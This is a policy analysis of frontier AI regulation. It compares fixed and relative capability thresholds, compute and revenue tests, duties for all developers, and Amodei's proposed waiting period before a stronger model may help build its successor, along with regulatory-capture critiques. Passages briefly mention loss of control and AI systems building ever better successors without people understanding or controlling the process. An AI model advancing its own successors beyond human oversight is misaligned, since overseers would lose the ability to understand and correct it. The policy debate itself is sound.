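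Anthropic also wanted its tests to leave a safety margin, so that a model that passed would still be below the danger level with six times the compute. In 2024 it admitted that its tests in one field were not designed to establish this margin. It had relied on observation and rough predictions because its methods did not allow it to predict with confidence.

The company now uses judgment instead of a number. It publishes a new risk analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. If the model is used only internally, the company must produce an analysis within 30 days of finding a significant increase in certain risks.

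These rules compare a model with what its own developer has studied, whereas the Partnership on AI compares it with the whole field. A company catching up with its rivals may release a model that is new to its staff but gives attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. Such a model may need a lot of testing but little delay.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

Unlike a fixed threshold, a relative one moves as the field advances. Suppose that models can help with a serious attack once they score 150 on some capability index, and that the best model scores 140 this year, 150 next year and 160 the year after. A rule covering every model within five points of the best would apply only to harmless models this year, and in the third year it would miss a dangerous model that scored 152. A fixed threshold of 150 would cover no models this year but might eventually cover almost all of them.

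The main company frameworks define some of their most important thresholds relative to a fixed baseline in the past. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares the help a model gives with the help available from 2021 tools, and Google DeepMind's comparable threshold assumes a world without generative AI. A new model therefore doesn't become acceptable merely because other models are equally dangerous. If last year's models were above these thresholds, the giant model would be too, and it would need similar safeguards.

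Meta's framework judges models relative to their rivals. Its threshold depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a Meta model could stay below the threshold because a rival has an equivalent one. This could let risk build up gradually.

A relative threshold is useful for choosing which models to test most thoroughly, since surprises are most likely in models that go beyond earlier ones. A fixed threshold is better for deciding which safeguards to require, because the ability to help with a biological weapon is still dangerous when several companies offer it.

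Fixed thresholds can become outdated, so the Code of Practice requires companies to define measurable tiers based on capability for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. A company whose model has passed every existing tier must therefore add a new one.

### Rules for the company instead of the model

Some duties make more sense applied to a developer than to a particular model. An employee who wants to report unsafe practices needs protection whichever model is involved. A company's security has to cover all its valuable weights and training systems. Incidents can also happen during training, before there is a finished model to classify.

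In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law that would consider both the size of a model and the finances of its developer. It would cover a company that trains models using more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic suggested that a capability threshold might become necessary as dangerous models get cheaper to train.

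The proposed duties cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen those three. A covered company would report on its overall risk at least every six months. It would publish a separate account of any new model that was materially more capable than its earlier ones or had materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. Outside evaluators would have to review the company's risk reports.

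The rule about weaker safeguards covers a case that tests of novelty miss. If a company removed the safeguards from a model people had used safely for a year, the model's weights and abilities would be the same, but it could be much more dangerous.

Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block or deter dangerous releases. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that requiring companies to publish information, as California already does, is no longer enough. Under the proposal, an agency could act if a company failed to carry out the required evaluation, or if the company's own assessment or an outside one found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases, and in extreme cases limits on models already in use.

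A test based on the developer's finances can exempt a very powerful model. A company that spent $900 million a year on research and earned $100 million would fall outside Anthropic's rule even if it trained the most powerful model in the world. Under SB 53, the same company would still have to report on the model and on critical incidents. A lower spending threshold would close some of this gap, but it would also cover more companies that can't easily afford to comply.

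### Where the rules disagree

The table assumes that the startup made the student and that the large company meets both revenue tests.

| Rule | Student | Giant |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Exempt from systemic-risk duties unless designated | Covered |
| SB 53 | Not covered | Covered |
| Companies' capability thresholds | Strong safeguards, if its maker has a framework | About the same safeguards as last year's models |
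| EU Code's comparison with earlier models | Does not apply | Possibly lighter duties |
| Partnership on AI | Middle tier | Middle tier, or top tier because of its compute |
| Anthropic's June proposal | Not covered | Covered |

If the large company had made the student, the answer would change under Anthropic's proposal, which would require the company's risk reports to cover every model it offers to outsiders, including small ones. SB 53 would still not require the company to report on the student, because that law defines a frontier model by compute.

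*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* places a system in the highest tier that any of four measures indicates: its capability, how independently it can act, how serious mistakes in its field would be, and its intended use and safety record. Compute can raise the tier but not lower it. The student's skill at attacks could put it in the top tier, where nobody may publish a model's weights.

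This approach would catch the student, but it could keep the giant in a high tier merely because of its compute. It would be better to let test results move a model up or down from its initial tier, which would remove most of the extra requirements for the giant and add some for the student.

### The case for one rule

Models below every threshold already cause harm. Puri's examples of cheap voice cloning and Kapoor and colleagues' findings on sexual images both involve models small enough to run on modest hardware. A law that covered only the largest models would do little for people who lose money to voice-cloning scams or find fake sexual images of themselves online.

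Thresholds also give companies a reason to stay just below them. A developer near 10^25 operations could train a slightly smaller model, then make up the lost capability with distillation or longer reasoning. A company close to $500 million in revenue might try to move part of its business into a separate company. SB 53 makes that harder by counting the revenue of affiliated companies.

Fixed size thresholds also go out of date, as Hooker warned, because training runs grow and better algorithms let smaller runs produce dangerous models. California will review its definitions every year from 2027, and the European Commission can change the EU threshold, but both have to keep up with these changes.

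Capability thresholds go out of date more slowly, but they give officials more discretion, which could be used to favor one company over another. One reason to take that worry seriously is that the framework under the June 2026 executive order is secret. A rule that applied equally to everyone would give officials less discretion.

Even a uniform rule requires judgment, because "test every model adequately" means different things for a music generator and for a model that can attack a power grid. Anthropic proposes to limit favoritism directly by holding models with equivalent capabilities to the same standards, letting companies challenge decisions in court, and possibly requiring the agency to sue before it could punish anyone.

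The practical objection to giving every model the same scrutiny is that skilled testers are scarce. One hundred full-time testers work about 200,000 hours a year. Public sites host millions of models, many of them slight variations on others. If there were two million, each would get six minutes. Those testers could instead spend 2,000 hours on each of 80 high-risk models and still have 40,000 hours left for spot checks and complaints.

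### Basic duties for everyone

The best answer to the case for uniformity is to give every developer basic duties and add more for dangerous models. The EU already does something like this. Companies that provide general-purpose models must respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data, and those whose models pose systemic risk must also test for dangers and reduce them.

The Partnership on AI follows the same principle. It recommends that even makers of specialized models with a low potential for harm test for misuse before release and tell users about the models' limits. Its middle tier covers models that impersonate voices or generate realistic images, as well as general chatbots, because the potential for fraud or fake images doesn't depend on what else a model can do.

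For these common harms, rules about what people do with a model are often more useful than rules about its release. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexual images of someone without consent, including fakes made with AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It applies to AI fakes regardless of the size or age of the model used.

But a law against misuse would not protect a hospital from an attacker who had downloaded the student model. For models like that, the basic duty could include quick automated tests for a few severe hazards before anyone publishes the weights. Fort's scans and Epoch AI's Firefox attacks cost so little that a startup could probably afford a standard set of tests for skill at software attacks. A model would need a full evaluation only if the quick tests gave a worrying result.

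Biological tests are harder to run this way, because publishing the questions could help attackers and many developers lack the expertise to interpret the answers. A government institute could run these tests privately for smaller companies. Some dangerous models would still pass a quick test, but a quick test is better than exempting models because they are small.

### Amodei's waiting period

Anthropic's June proposal was mostly about testing and releases. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would also control how companies use their models internally. A company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government or licensed testers would examine the model, and the company would have to admit outside evaluators, as Amodei had proposed in September. The government could block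 a model's release or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.

The most novel part is a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build the next one. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it substantially. It is meant to keep AI systems from building ever better successors without people understanding or controlling the process.

Unlike a release delay, this would in principle let a company sell the new model during the wait while its own researchers kept using the old one. That would answer the AI Futures Project's complaint that release delays leave insiders free to race ahead. But inspectors would have to distinguish AI research from ordinary programming, which could be difficult when the same model does both.

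Amodei applies the wait to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so whether a company has to wait depends on which earlier model it uses for comparison. Suppose "significantly greater" means five points on an index, and a company improves its models by four points every month. If it always compares a new model with the last one, it will never have to wait. If it compares the new model with the last one that completed a wait, the second improvement brings the total to eight points, and the company has to wait again. The law would need to require the second comparison to stop companies from avoiding the wait by releasing small improvements.

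In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimated how much time the wait would gain, generously assuming that it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. In the median result, the wait delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI's ability to automate nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, but the range of possible results was wide. Lifland supported the idea but wanted a longer wait and limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

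Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Lifland estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because other research continued. The 14-day wait, though shorter, would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it.

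Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day offer almost indescribably inadequate. Häggström supposed that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach extremely powerful AI. Even if every wait delayed the next generation by the full 14 days, six waits would gain only 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18 months on the same assumption, though Lifland's much lower estimates suggest that the waits can't simply be added together.

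Lifland also doubts that officials can avoid disputed judgments about when to block a model, because methods for assessing risk are still too weak. Lifland would still give the government this power, since trusting companies to judge their own models seems worse. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that independent assessors could eventually enforce a limit on total risk, for example less than 1 percent existential risk a month. This would limit risk directly instead of using size or capability as a stand-in. But a steady 1 percent a month is about 11 percent a year, and nobody can yet measure such risks reliably enough to distinguish a 1 percent risk from a 2 percent risk.

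### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company would use regulation to hold back its competitors. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance while businesses with many small custom models cannot (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

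The concern about fixed costs is reasonable. A $5 million audit would take 1 percent of a company's revenue if that revenue were $500 million, but half if it were $10 million. But the thresholds in Anthropic's June proposal would exempt nearly all the small businesses Sacks describes, so the objection is strongest against a law without those thresholds.

But the exemption that protects startups also exempts the student. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and customize. The quick tests described above would cost startups something, but far less than a full audit.

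Dave Karpf makes nearly the opposite criticism. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's proposals "all benefit Anthropic" because they would make competitors adopt practices Anthropic already had. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but does not want AI companies to design their own regulation. He would rather see existing agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce the law more aggressively.

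Karpf also doubts that evaluators inside a company can stay independent. If the company's funders pay them, they have a reason to be lenient, and if they earn a fifth as much as the engineers beside them, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. Bank supervisors have authority because the government requires banks to admit them. Amodei's November outline partly addresses this by making evaluators a legal requirement. Anthropic's June proposal had also suggested pooled industry funding, a waiting period before evaluators could join a developer, and random assignment of evaluators in high-stakes cases.

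Whether the waiting period would favor Anthropic depends on what the law compares each new model with. If it compared each model with the best in the industry, only the leader would have to wait, and its rivals could use the time to catch up. If it compared each model with the same company's earlier ones, every large developer would have to wait, and the leader would be more likely to stay ahead. The second version would benefit Anthropic whenever it was in the lead, but it would also do more to slow the whole industry.
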